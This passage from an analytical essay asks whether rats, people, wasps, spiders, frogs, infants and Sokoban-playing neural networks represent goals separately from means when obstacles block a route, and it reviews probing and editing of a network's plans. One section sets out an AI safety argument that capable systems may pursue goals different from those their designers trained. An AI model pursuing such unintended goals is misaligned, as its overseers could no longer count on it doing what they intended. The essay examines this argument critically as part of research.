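The planner takes path 3 because it has removed a link that both shorter paths need. Its values for those paths account for having to come back. The cached-value learner tries path 1 again and, after failing there enough times, tries path 2. An agent with a successor representation, which stores predicted visits to places, would make the same mistake. If the rats chose from memory, they knew that two of their paths shared a part, which is more than storing a goal separately from a summary of each path.

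But the rats may not have chosen from memory. Tolman's laboratory used both enclosed and elevated mazes, and on an elevated maze, which has no walls, a rat at the choice point might see that the block also cuts off path 2. Z. Y. Kuo raised the possibility of "forced movement" in the title of a 1937 paper. The rats would not need insight if the shape of the maze and the way they turned round at the block tended to carry them into path 3. Attempts to repeat the original result had mixed success. A convincing version would hide the block from the choice point and swap the sides on which paths 2 and 3 leave that point.

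Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1992), a reprint of a 1946 paper, describes a later maze experiment from the same laboratory. Rats learned a roundabout route to food, then found that route blocked and many new paths leading off in different directions. About 36 per cent chose the path that ended near the old location of the food, far more than chose any other. However, a lamp had shone near the food during training, so the rats could have headed for the light.

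*Of Rats And Men* (2013), an article on the website of the radio station WVAS, gives the popular conclusion that Tolman's experiments convincingly showed the need for something like a mental map. Kim is more sceptical in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (2022). As far as he knows, psychology textbooks have never mentioned the follow-up studies, and he says many psychologists have taken the defeat of behaviourism for granted partly because of Tolman's results.

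Tolman and colleagues also defined "expectation" in a way that limits what it can explain. Under specified test conditions, they counted a rat as expecting food at a place if and only if it ran down a certain path. The expectation therefore can't cause the rat to choose that path, because having the expectation is defined as choosing it. A causal explanation would need independent evidence of the expectation, such as a change in the rat's behaviour when an experimenter interferes with it.

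An abstract in World Wide's *successor representation*, a collection of research talks, describes mice that learned to use the edge of an obstacle as a subgoal, a place to run to on the way to another. When the researchers used neural manipulations to interrupt the mice's exploratory runs toward the edge, the mice did not learn the subgoal. The researchers concluded that mice discover subgoals through their own actions and then add them to a map-like representation. If so, the means a mouse uses to reach a goal may depend heavily on movements it has already made, even when it can use those means flexibly later.

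### Changed rewards and changed routes in people

Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, compared how people adjust to the two kinds of change. Participants learned which of two starting points led through a series of steps to the larger reward. They then began partway along and discovered that either the rewards or the links between steps had changed. The researchers then asked them about the starting points again. Both changes made the previously worse starting point the better one, but participants had to work this out because they had not travelled from either starting point since the change.

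A revaluation score measures how far people's preferences changed, with 0 meaning no change and 1 a complete reversal. According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, which compares its model with these data, the average score for 58 people was 0.52 after a change in rewards and 0.45 after a change in transitions (standard error 0.02 for each). The difference was modest but statistically significant.

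Someone using only cached values would score about zero on both tests, so people evidently store something more. Someone using only a successor representation would score about zero when the transitions changed, while a planner that learned equally well about rewards and transitions would score the same on both tests. People scored about 87 per cent as high for transitions as for rewards, which is much closer to the planner. Momennejad and colleagues take the remaining gap as evidence that people rely partly on stored predictions of future states. But the same average could come from a few people who never adjusted to new transitions, or from many who adjusted slightly too little.

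A newer experiment found a much larger gap. In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) tested 520 drinkers online, half of them high-risk drinkers. Participants looked for hidden cash in a virtual apartment or for drinks in a virtual bar. They had 24 trials to learn which of four paths was best, then nine trials in the later part of the environment to discover a change. They then returned to the start and made five test choices without seeing the results.

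The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment experiment adjusted to most changes in rewards far more often than to changes in transitions. After a transition change, they switched paths no more often than in a control condition that gave them no reason to switch. So although they had learned where the money was and could respond when it moved, they failed to use what they had just seen about where the paths now led.

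This looks like a successor representation, but an agent with an ordinary successor representation would tend to miss a large new reward on a path it had learned to avoid. In another condition, participants found such a reward about as well as they found other new rewards. Musial and colleagues consider two explanations. People may store predictions that assume random choices later on, so that paths they usually avoid still affect the predictions. Or they may plan with a model of single links but learn about rewards faster than about links. The first explanation fitted the choices slightly better, but the researchers could not rule out the second.

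If the first explanation is right, people have the successor representation's usual trouble with a blocked link. If the second is right, they have the kind of means representation they need but are slow to correct it, and might do so after a few more failures. The task may also have been unusually hard, because every transition between the third and fourth stages changed at once and participants saw the results only three times from each place. A locked door is usually a much clearer sign that a route is no longer available.

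The virtual bar also seemed to make both high-risk and low-risk drinkers rely more on cached values and less on stored predictions. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, high-risk drinkers did not rely on stored predictions more than low-risk drinkers did.

### From an unwanted pellet to a blocked path

A rat passes the devaluation test by pressing the lever less once the pellets have lost their value. To do this, it needs to know that the lever brings pellets and that it no longer wants them, but it doesn't need to know another way to get anything. A rat whose path to food is blocked has to keep wanting the food, give up that path and choose another means that will work. Passing the devaluation test is therefore only indirect evidence that a rat can overcome an obstacle in this way.

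Experiments with people provide evidence for this possibility. Momennejad and colleagues liken changes in transitions to spatial detours, and in both human experiments people handled these changes less well than changes in reward. Musial and colleagues also note that a successor representation is enough to pass a standard devaluation test.

Habits give some reason to expect a connection. Nelson remarks that someone may keep flicking a light switch on entering a dark room even after the switch has broken. The same stored response would make the person slow to stop when light became unwanted and slow to look for a torch when the switch failed. Similarly, damage to the posterior dorsomedial striatum, a region deep in the brain, left rats insensitive both to devaluation and to changes in the effects of their actions. However, those rats only had to press a lever less, not find another route.

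No published study appears to have tested the same rats on both devaluation and blocked paths, though one would not be difficult to design. Rats could learn a three-path maze like Tolman and Honzik's, with high walls and one food at the end, and learn to press a lever for another food. The experimenter could spoil the lever's food and test whether the rats still press when no food is delivered, then block the shared stretch of the maze and record which path each rat tries first after turning back. If both abilities depend on representing the goal separately from the means, the rats that keep pressing for the spoiled food should also try path 2, and damage to the dorsomedial striatum should impair both abilities. If many rats stop pressing but still try path 2, representing the goal separately is not enough, and these rats lack knowledge of the individual links in their routes.

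## Do wasps, spiders, frogs and infants find another way?

### The wasp and the cricket

The best-known example of an animal that can't find another way is the digger wasp *Sphex*, which paralyses a cricket as food for her young. She drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes in alone, then comes out and pulls it inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is in the burrow, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. In the popular version, which the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963, she never pulls the cricket straight in, and one wasp repeated the routine forty times. Hofstadter later coined "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent, and Millikan wrote that the wasp seems not to understand the purpose of what she does.

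Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, whose own results were mixed. Fabre believed God had given each species a fixed instinct, and treated the wasps that changed their behaviour as exceptions. Keijzer also collected later versions of the test.

| Observer | Wasps | Result of moving the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis*, first colony | One wasp went in alone 40 times, and the others he tested were as persistent |
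| Fabre, 1879 | Same species, second colony | The first wasp pulled the cricket straight in after two or three repeats, and others followed sooner or later |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, 1900 | One American *Sphex* | Took the prey straight in on each of three days, after seven repeats at most |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila campestris* | Up to 20 repeats before the wasp stopped going in first |
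| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repeats |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 American *Sphex* | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, and 10 pulled the prey in sooner |

Jane Brockmann's test was the most systematic. She put the prey in 15 places between 2 and 8 centimetres from the burrow. Five of the remaining nine wasps gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. When she finally put the prey where the wasp had left it, the wasp always pulled it in.

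The repeated visit may also be useful. Walter Teschner noted that some wasps turn round inside the burrow so they can come out head first and grab the prey. Parasites might make another inspection worthwhile, and Brockmann thought repositioning the prey kept it from getting stuck in the tunnel. We therefore can't tell from the repetition alone whether a wasp repeats the visit because it is useful or because it can't stop.

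Moving the cricket is a disturbance, and the wasp corrects it every time by fetching the cricket back, but she often doesn't skip a step. Forty repeats therefore don't show that she lacks a goal. Breaking the routine doesn't show that she has one either, because responses often weaken when an animal repeats them many times in a few minutes. If the urge to inspect fades, the next step is to pull the cricket in.

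One of Teschner's wasps had a burrow on a steep slope, and six times she failed to grab her caterpillar quickly enough after turning round at the entrance. The seventh time, she held it by the middle, dragged it above the opening and braked it with her legs while she turned. She seems to have found a new means to the same end rather than just leaving out a step, although a single success could also have come from chance variation in her grip.

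Gerard Baerends's other experiments reveal more about what a wasp can represent. The species he studied feeds several larvae in separate nests. By changing the contents of artificial plaster nests, he showed that a wasp inspects each nest and then adjusts how many caterpillars she brings to it, and that this adjustment sometimes lasts into the next day. She must store some information about what each nest needs. This could be a simple form of goal representation, but Baerends changed only how much food she had to bring, not how she could bring it.

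### Spiders that look before they walk

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders and often approach them by a roundabout path. Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, gave 624 laboratory-reared *Portia fimbriata* a choice between two such paths:

1. The spider starts on a tower 25 centimetres high. It can see two dishes, one of which has a dead spider dangling above it. The researchers jiggle this lure with a magnet until the spider turns toward it.
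2. Each dish hangs at the end of a bent aluminium rod, which begins as a vertical pole standing on the floor.
3. The spider has to climb down and walk to a pole. After it leaves the tower, it can't see the lure again until it is well along the route.
4. The first pole it touches counts as its choice.

In some layouts, the spider had to walk away from the lure to reach the correct pole, and in others it had to walk past the wrong pole first. Most of the spiders that touched a pole chose the correct one, and the result was statistically significant in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, very few spiders chose either pole when the lure was in one of the two dishes.

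Of the spiders that chose the correct pole, 35 per cent gave up before reaching the dish, and another 21 per cent reached it but didn't attack the lure. Spiders on the wrong route gave up more often, nearly half of them at the top of the first pole. They couldn't see the lure from there, so they may have compared the view with something they remembered. Tarsitano and Jackson did not know how the spiders decided to give up.

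Tarsitano and Jackson looked for a simple rule based on the type of route, such as its direction round the tower, to explain the spiders' choices, but found none. They suggested studying how the spider scans the scene before it sets off. A scanning rule might explain the choices. For example, the spider could look at the prey, follow its support with its eyes, look back at the prey if the support ends in a gap, and walk to wherever an unbroken support meets the floor. It would then be working backwards from the goal, as the planner on the two-route map did, but by looking at the actual rods instead of a stored model. After scanning, it would only have to remember the position of one pole.

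Later tests are consistent with this possibility. *Arthropod Intelligence?* describes a version in which the tower and both walkways stand in a pan of water. *Portia* avoids water, and the spider must first walk directly away from the lures. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports that spiders of all 15 species tested chose the correct walkway significantly more often than the wrong one, and attributes this to an action plan held in memory. But the plan could be the whole route or only its starting point.

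In *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary* (2019), Cross and Jackson varied both the goal and the means in the same experiment. From a tower, each *Portia africana* saw either dead prey spiders or pieces of dead leaf. An indirect walkway always led to the prey or leaves, and some of the *Portia* also had a causeway straight across the water. A wall hid the prey or leaves once the *Portia* left the tower.

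| In view from the tower | Causeway | Went straight ahead | Went to the walkway | Left the apparatus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prey | Present | 49 | 11 | 9 |
| Prey | Absent | 22 | 38 | 12 |
| Leaf pieces | Present | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Leaf pieces | Absent | 4 | 0 | 21 |

Replacing the prey with leaves changes only the goal, while removing the causeway changes only the available means. The spiders' choices depended on both, so neither a fixed tendency to approach prey nor a preference for walkways can explain them. A rule for scanning back from the prey could still explain them, because the spider would start scanning only when it saw prey and would find whichever path was there.

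The way the researchers selected trials also makes the results look more like planning. They counted a choice only if the spider had spent at least four minutes looking at the important parts of the scene and then gone fairly directly to one of the paths. Even so, 22 spiders headed toward the water when there was no causeway, and only 12 of the 38 that chose the walkway completed it within 45 minutes without doubling back. By contrast, 41 of the 49 that chose the causeway crossed it.

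Cross and Jackson conclude that *Portia* plans ahead using an internal representation of the problem. They reject the suggestions that it makes up for a small brain with simple rules, or that it uses "extended cognition" instead of internal representation. They cite *Extended spider cognition* for the second suggestion, but that paper also describes spiders as behaving as if they planned routes in advance, so the disagreement is about how spiders choose their routes. The experiments show that *Portia* can choose a detour before trying anything else, but they don't test what it does when its chosen route fails.

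### Frogs at a fence

*Towards the Self-constructive Brain* (Corbacho, 2018) describes experiments of this kind, in which a fence of thin stakes stood between a frog and a worm. When the fence was 10 centimetres wide, the frog went round it without training. When it was 20 centimetres wide, the frog went straight towards the worm and pushed repeatedly against the fence, as James's iron filings press against the card. After several trials, it learned to sidestep and go round the wide fence without touching it.

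Corbacho and the neuroscientist Michael Arbib built a computer model of this behaviour. Its central part, a heading map, represents how strongly the frog tends to move in each direction. The worm makes directions near it more attractive, and the fence makes the directions it covers less attractive. Suppose, for illustration, that the worm's attraction extends 35 degrees to either side and the frog is 10 centimetres from the middle of the fence. The narrow fence covers about 27 degrees on each side, so some directions past its ends remain attractive. The wide fence covers 45 degrees on each side, so no direction past its ends is attractive. A frog that works this way can get round a narrow fence without representing a route, as a robot using the Bug algorithms can.

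To explain how frogs learn to get round the wide fence, the model adds new parts:

1. The frog bumps into the fence, and the contact makes it sidestep.
2. After several sidesteps, it happens to reach the end of the fence. The worm appears in the open, and the heading map changes unexpectedly.
3. The model links this change to sidestepping. It builds a predictive schema, which predicts how a sidestep will change the map, and a dual schema, which selects a sidestep to produce the map the frog needs.
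4. A separate goal schema specifies that map, with the worm centred and within reach.

The model corrects the two new schemas using different errors:

prediction error = actual map − predicted map

performance error = desired map − actual map

The frog uses the first error to learn what sidestepping does and the second to choose better sidesteps. The model represents goal and means separately, because the desired map could change while the prediction stayed the same.

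The experiments don't show that real frogs do this. A frog with cached values would also learn to sidestep at a wide fence if sidestepping had led to worms. A more informative experiment would train frogs with worms, then put a refuge behind the fence and frighten the frogs. Frogs that had learned how sidestepping changes their position could use it to reach the refuge at once, while frogs that had only learned to sidestep when they saw a worm behind a fence would have to learn again.

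Corbacho uses the same kind of model for toads that lose their usual means of catching prey. Before the mouth opens, a toad's nervous system has to delay the signal to the muscles that close the jaw, and the hypoglossal nerve helps produce this delay. When researchers cut the nerve on both sides, the toads lunged at mealworms without opening their mouths, and their success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to zero. It returned to 100 per cent within five or six weeks, as they learned to open their jaws again and lunge farther. One toad first opened its mouth again on its second trial, on the day of the surgery, while another took until its 16th trial, on the fifth day.

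The toads had no other working method ready, so this was an unsolved obstacle. Corbacho argues that they probably learned by comparing what their jaws did with what they expected, because the environment gave them no direct reward after the injury. That is plausible for the first mouth openings, which came before the toads could catch anything. But chance variation might also have produced those openings, and later catches could have strengthened whatever worked. The toads kept trying to catch prey while their means failed, but this could reflect a persistent urge to feed.

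### Infants, strings and cloths

The Swiss developmental psychologist Jean Piaget thought that infants first clearly separate means from ends when they remove an obstacle to reach something. In *The Origins of Intelligence in Children*, he described how his son Laurent, at about seven and a half months, wanted a matchbox that Piaget was holding behind his other hand. Laurent struck the hand out of the way and took the box. Younger infants repeat actions that happen to have interesting results, so on Piaget's account their ends emerge from their actions. Laurent wanted the box before he acted, and he struck the hand only as a means of preparing to grasp the box, since the strike didn't bring it any closer.

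Piaget also described an earlier, intermediate case, quoted in *A Pragmatic Turn in the Study of Early Executive Functions*. At six months, Laurent couldn't reach a piece of paper on the hood of his bassinet. He shook himself and waved his arms, as he always did at distant objects, then seemed to look for a string hanging from the hood. He pulled the string harder and harder while staring at the paper, and when the paper was about to fall, he let go of the string and grabbed the paper. He did this several times. His gaze suggests that the paper was his goal, but pulling the string might have been another of his usual reactions to distant objects.

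Later researchers have often used a cloth instead of a string. The infant can't reach a toy on the far end of the cloth but can pull the cloth to bring the toy closer. In a 1999 study of this task, Peter Willatts concluded that infants pulled the cloth intentionally at 8 months. That fits with *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development*, which reports that infants discover the effect of pulling at around 7 to 9 months.

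An intentional pull is hard to tell from one that happens to work. *Twelve-Month-Old Infants Anticipatorily Plan Their Actions According to Expected Object Weight* counted failed pulls as directed at retrieving a block only if the infant looked at the block before reaching for the cloth and while pulling it. This criterion excludes infants who are just playing with the cloth, but not those who have learned to pull whenever they see a toy on a cloth.

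*The emergence of use of a rake-like tool* challenges Willatts's conclusion, arguing that infants may have an automatic cloth-pulling action and that many early successes may be accidents. A small movement of the cloth moves the toy, which attracts the infant's attention, and the infant grabs the toy once it is close enough. The same paper followed infants as they learned to use a rake. Some succeeded early when the toy was already touching the rake, but real understanding appeared only after about 18 months.

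Giving infants a choice of means is a stricter test. When only one of several strings is attached to the toy, an infant who pulls automatically will often pull the wrong one. *Sensorimotor Contingencies as a Key Drive of Development* reports that young infants have great difficulty with this task. This is a reason to doubt that they represent what pulling each string will do, although they may also find it hard to see which string is attached or to resist pulling the nearest one.

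Ten-month-olds can distinguish between goal and means when they watch someone else. In an experiment described in *Shifting goals*, infants learned to use a cane to get a toy and then saw another person use one. The trained infants looked longer when the person went for a new toy than when the person used a new cane to get the old toy. Infants who had no training, or had only watched someone use a cane, showed no systematic pattern. Practice with a means seems to help infants notice the goal it serves. But these looking times don't show that an infant whose own cane stopped working would find another way to the toy.

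### Different obstacles, different evidence

| Case | Obstacle | Evidence about the goal | Evidence about the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasp whose prey moves | Disturbance | She fetches the prey back, but a fixed routine could do this | Leaving out a step may only reflect a weaker urge to inspect |
| *Portia* on the tower | Detour | Chooses the walkway for prey and never for leaves | Usually chooses the walkway only when there is no causeway |
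| Frog at a wide fence | Detour, at first also unsolved | Keeps trying to reach the worm | Changes after several trials, which cached values could explain |
| Toad with a cut nerve | Unsolved obstacle | Keeps lunging at prey | Finds a new movement, with full recovery taking weeks |
| Infant pulling a cloth | Unsolved until the infant learns to pull | Looks at the toy while pulling | Has difficulty choosing the one string that works |

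*Portia* provides the best evidence here that an animal can use information about goal and means together before it acts. The frogs and toads provide better evidence that an animal can keep trying after a means fails, but they change their behaviour slowly. Neither confirms the claim about obstacles, which requires both abilities in the same animal.

None of these experiments clearly tests a blocked route, but *Portia* would be a good candidate for such a test. A researcher could let the spider see two walkways that both lead to the prey, wait until it reached the start of one, and then block that walkway with water. If the spider remembered both routes, it should go to the other walkway without climbing the tower to look again. If it had stored only one starting point, it should return to the tower, wander or give up. A second group could see the same two walkways with only one leading to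 prey. If these spiders went to the other walkway just as often after the block, the first group's success would not show that they remembered where the other walkway led.

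## What is found inside artificial agents that get round obstacles?

Researchers can record the activity of every unit in a neural network while it works on a problem, change some of that activity, and run the same problem again. They can then check directly whether an agent that gets round obstacles represents its goal separately from its means. Nobody can intervene in a *Portia* this way to change the walkway it has chosen.

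### Clean and messy goals

According to one argument in AI safety, we can infer that a system has goals from how it handles obstacles, without examining its internals. Long tasks, such as large engineering projects, involve many unforeseen obstacles. A system that drifted toward a new target at each obstacle would rarely finish, so one that reliably finishes must keep returning to its original target. The argument defines wanting something as returning to a target in this way. A chess program wants checkmate in this sense because it tends to reach checkmate whatever its opponent does. What a system wants may differ from what its designers trained it to achieve. Similarly, humans evolved desires that helped their ancestors leave descendants, but people with those desires invented birth control to avoid having children.

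The argument predicts that AI systems will get better at dealing with blocked routes as they get better at long tasks, but it doesn't explain how they will do this. If wanting just means returning to a target despite obstacles, then wanting can't explain that behaviour, just as Tolman's "expectation" couldn't explain which path a rat took.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two ways an artificial agent might produce goal-directed behaviour. In clean goal-directedness, the agent has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever goal is in the slot, using a model of the world and reasoning about means. In messy goal-directedness, the behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular situations trigger, and the goals are hard to separate from the skills.

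Suppose a delivery robot finds its usual bridge closed. A clean robot still has the address in its goal slot, so its engine can look for another crossing, including a ferry it has never used. A messy robot might turn back at barriers and follow other vans, which would often get it to the next bridge but probably not onto the ferry. If the address changes, the clean robot should be as good at reaching the new address as the old one, but the messy robot may have heuristics that only work on its old round.

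Carlsmith gives a human example of the second difference. Two equally capable people apply for a job on a factory farm. Fred loves the work, while Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Bob will probably do the job worse, because his compassion affects both what he wants and how well he can handle the animals.

Carlsmith treats the difference as a matter of degree and places humans somewhere in the middle. Having to cope with many environments favours explicit reasoning about means, while having to act fast in a few favours heuristics. A bond trader with good rules of thumb may beat one who reasons through every trade, even though the same rules would fail in another market. An agent's success at familiar obstacles therefore can't show whether it reasons about means or relies on heuristics, since broad training could have given it a heuristic for each obstacle.

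### Reading a plan in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a careless push can make the level impossible. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced the DRC, a type of network that repeats its computation several times before each move. They trained it on Sokoban by reward alone, without giving it a model of the game or a planning procedure. It rivalled systems that had both, and it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move.

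In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network represented its moves about 50 steps in advance. It sometimes paced in cycles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the agent's plan one square at a time. They asked from which direction the agent would next step onto each square, and in which direction it would next push a box off that square. Each answer was up, down, left, right or never. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predicted the answers from the activity of the 32 units at a square. Probes that received only the picture of the board did far worse, so most of the probes' accuracy must have come from the network's own computation. When the researchers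 drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with a few mistakes.

These plans changed as the network computed. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a corridor to a nearby target. The box would have blocked the corridor, and the agent couldn't have reached the other side to push it further. Over the next few rounds of computation, before the agent had pushed anything, the network replaced this plan with a longer route that worked.

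Bush and colleagues also describe levels where a wall appears partway through and blocks the obvious route for a box, and the agent plans another route. In other levels a wall disappears, and the agent plans a better route. They designed these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the examples don't show how often the agent recovers. The agent also has an easier task than the planner on the two-route map, because the agent sees the whole board at every step.

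### Editing the plan

A network might contain a readable plan without using it. To test this, Bush and colleagues changed the plan and watched what the agent did. They gave the agent a short and a long route in each of 400 levels. In 200 the routes were for walking to the boxes, and in the other 200 they were for pushing one box to a target. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They added the activity pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with patterns from untrained probes.

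| Layer edited | Long walk, trained probe | Long walk, untrained probe | Long push, trained probe | Long push, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes' results varied widely, but the trained probes did better in every comparison. The agent was evidently using the plan.

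The researchers counted an edit as successful only if the agent still got every box onto a target, so the result is also relevant to the claim about obstacles. A successful edit removed the agent's preferred means but left its goal in place, which is the first step of the claim. The agent also worked out most of the new route, but the researchers supplied its beginning, so these edits don't show that the agent could have found the alternative without help.

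### How the network backs out of a dead end

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how another DRC network builds its plans. The network has 96 channels, each with one unit for every square of the board. In 59 of them, which they call path channels, activity at a square represents a direction in which a box or the agent will move from there. Another eight mainly represent where the targets are. The rest represent the next move or have no clear meaning.

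When the researchers erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

The network builds a route in four steps:

1. The picture of the board starts activity in the path channels next to boxes and targets.
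2. Small sets of weights, the same for every square, extend each route a square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. For example, activity for "push right" at one square produces activity for "push right" at the next square along.
3. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases its last few moves.
4. When two routes for the same box compete, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

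In one large level, the network traced a route backward from a target until it came to a fork. It went straight because the weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning. Farther along, the route turned and ran into a wall. Negative activity then spread back along that branch and weakened it. The other branch grew and joined a route coming from the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network didn't backtrack and planned a route through the wall.

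This resembles how the planner on the two-route map deleted a link and recomputed its values. The weights in the second step are part of a transition model, since they represent where a push in each direction moves a box. The network learned them from reward alone, so researchers can't tell just from how an agent was trained whether it has a means representation.

### How separate are goal and means here?

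The network represents where boxes should go separately from how to get them there. The target squares have their own channels and change with each level, while the weights that extend routes stay the same, so if a target moves, the same weights build a different route. Taufeeque and colleagues also changed the weights without changing the targets. A network trained on 10 × 10 boards solved a 40 × 40 level after they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, which kept longer routes stable.

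The network's preference for short solutions, by contrast, exists only in the process that finds the means, so nobody could change one without changing the other. During training, the network lost 0.1 points for each step, so the reward encouraged it to finish quickly. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that activity in the path channels did not get weaker as routes got longer. The network tends to choose short routes because they join up first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths.

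The path channels mix goal and means. Targets add positive activity and obstacles add negative activity, so Taufeeque and colleagues compare the result to the action values that a cached-value learner stores. Unlike a cached-value learner, the network still has both the goal and the means after combining them, because it can read the targets from the board again and it keeps its weights.

In Carlsmith's terms, the network has a slot for where the boxes should go but not for what it should do with them. Its weights start routes at anything that looks like a target, so making the agent push boxes into corners instead would require drawing targets there or changing the weights. The network is therefore cleaner than a tangle of heuristics, but its planning engine works for only one kind of goal.

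The DRC's design may have encouraged this arrangement, since its units form a grid that matches the board and it repeats its computation before every move. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network with a different design, but they leave open whether agents in general can learn to plan in environments in general.

### A model recovered from choices

Could an agent be good at many goals without any model of its world? In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that intelligent behaviour needs no such model, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that limits how far this can be true. It rests on three assumptions:

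- **The environment:** it has a finite number of states, the agent can always see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. There are at least two actions, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes.
- **The goals:** each is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have the goal of either repairing a machine in several steps or finding an engineer.
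- **The agent:** for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. An observer who sees only what the agent does when given different goals can then calculate an estimate, P̂, whose error is limited:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, take the rat's lever, which delivers a pellet eight times in ten. Suppose a very capable rat can take on any goal an experimenter gives it, including this one: "Either ring the bell and then get pellets from at most 60 of your next 100 presses, or blow the whistle and then get pellets from more than 60." The rat should blow the whistle, because it is much more likely to get more than 60 pellets. If the experimenter raises the threshold from 60 to 90, the rat should ring the bell. It should switch at a threshold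 of about 80, which lets the experimenter infer, without looking inside the rat, that the lever works about 80 per cent of the time.

If P is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the formula limits the error to 0.06 for goals with up to 101 subgoals. For an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, the limit rises to 0.18, but it falls to 0.02 if the agent maintains that rate for goals with 10,001 subgoals. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover these probabilities from the choices of an agent that pursues only outcomes of its next action.

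They also tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error was still low and fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem does not show that an agent stores its model separately from its goals. Richens and colleagues point out that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning. For example, an agent's policy could be an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and every history. An observer could look up goals involving bells and whistles and work out the figure of 80 per cent from the listed actions, although no entry records what the lever does. If the lever broke, the table would have the same problem as the cached-value learner, but with far more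 entries to correct.

The theorem also doesn't cover blocked routes, because it assumes that transition probabilities never change, and closing a link changes one. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt, and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose a gate has a lamp that is red whenever the gate is locked. An agent pursuing different goals in an unchanging world only needs to know that the red lamp and the locked gate go together. If somebody removes the bulb, the agent has to know whether the lamp controls the lock or the lock controls the lamp. The same asymmetry appeared on the two-route map, where the successor representation could adapt to a moved reward but not to a broken link.

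*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to policies that choose partly at random. The first extension is relevant here because an agent often can't see that a route has closed until it gets there. But we would still need evidence from inside the agent to show that it keeps the model in a separate store, rather than only encoding it in the policy.

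### Can anyone identify the goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either behaviour or internal states can reveal an agent's goal objectively. Their behavioural examples concern a mouse that is placed in a grid and may or may not want cheese. One proposed measure is how well the mouse's movements fit the hypothesis that it is doing its best to get cheese. If there is no cheese in the grid, every movement is equally good for getting it, so a searching mouse looks the same as a wandering one. Even when there is cheese, the mouse's movements may fit several goals, such as getting this piece of cheese, getting any cheese, or ending its hunger. If a second mouse wants the cheese too, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable.

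It can be hard to identify an agent's goal by looking inside it, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, and part of the goal may lie outside the agent. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow, for example, may be searching for cheese without representing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance, and the researchers concluded that such networks do not directly encode goals.

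That experiment shows less than they claim. Two networks can do the same computation with their units in a different order, so their raw weights may look unrelated. The Sokoban researchers instead looked at the units' activity and related it to what the agent went on to do. Taufeeque and colleagues used an automatic version of this method to find path channels in four other networks they had trained separately. Researchers can still find out what a particular network represents, even if a universal goal detector is impossible.

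Interventions such as outcome devaluation can also narrow down the possible goals. They won't fully describe what the mouse wants, but the claim about obstacles requires only evidence that a state representing the outcome persists when the means changes.

Richens and colleagues raise another problem with editing an agent's internal model. Researchers who expect the agent to adapt sensibly to the edit may be assuming that it has a causal model in the first place, which would make the argument circular. But the expectation can be wrong. In Sokoban, editing the first layer failed to produce the long push in more than 40% of levels.

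Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. They prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations, without looking for a goal inside the agent. Such simulations could show which obstacles an agent overcomes, but two agents might overcome the same obstacles for different reasons.

### Walls, keys and a language model

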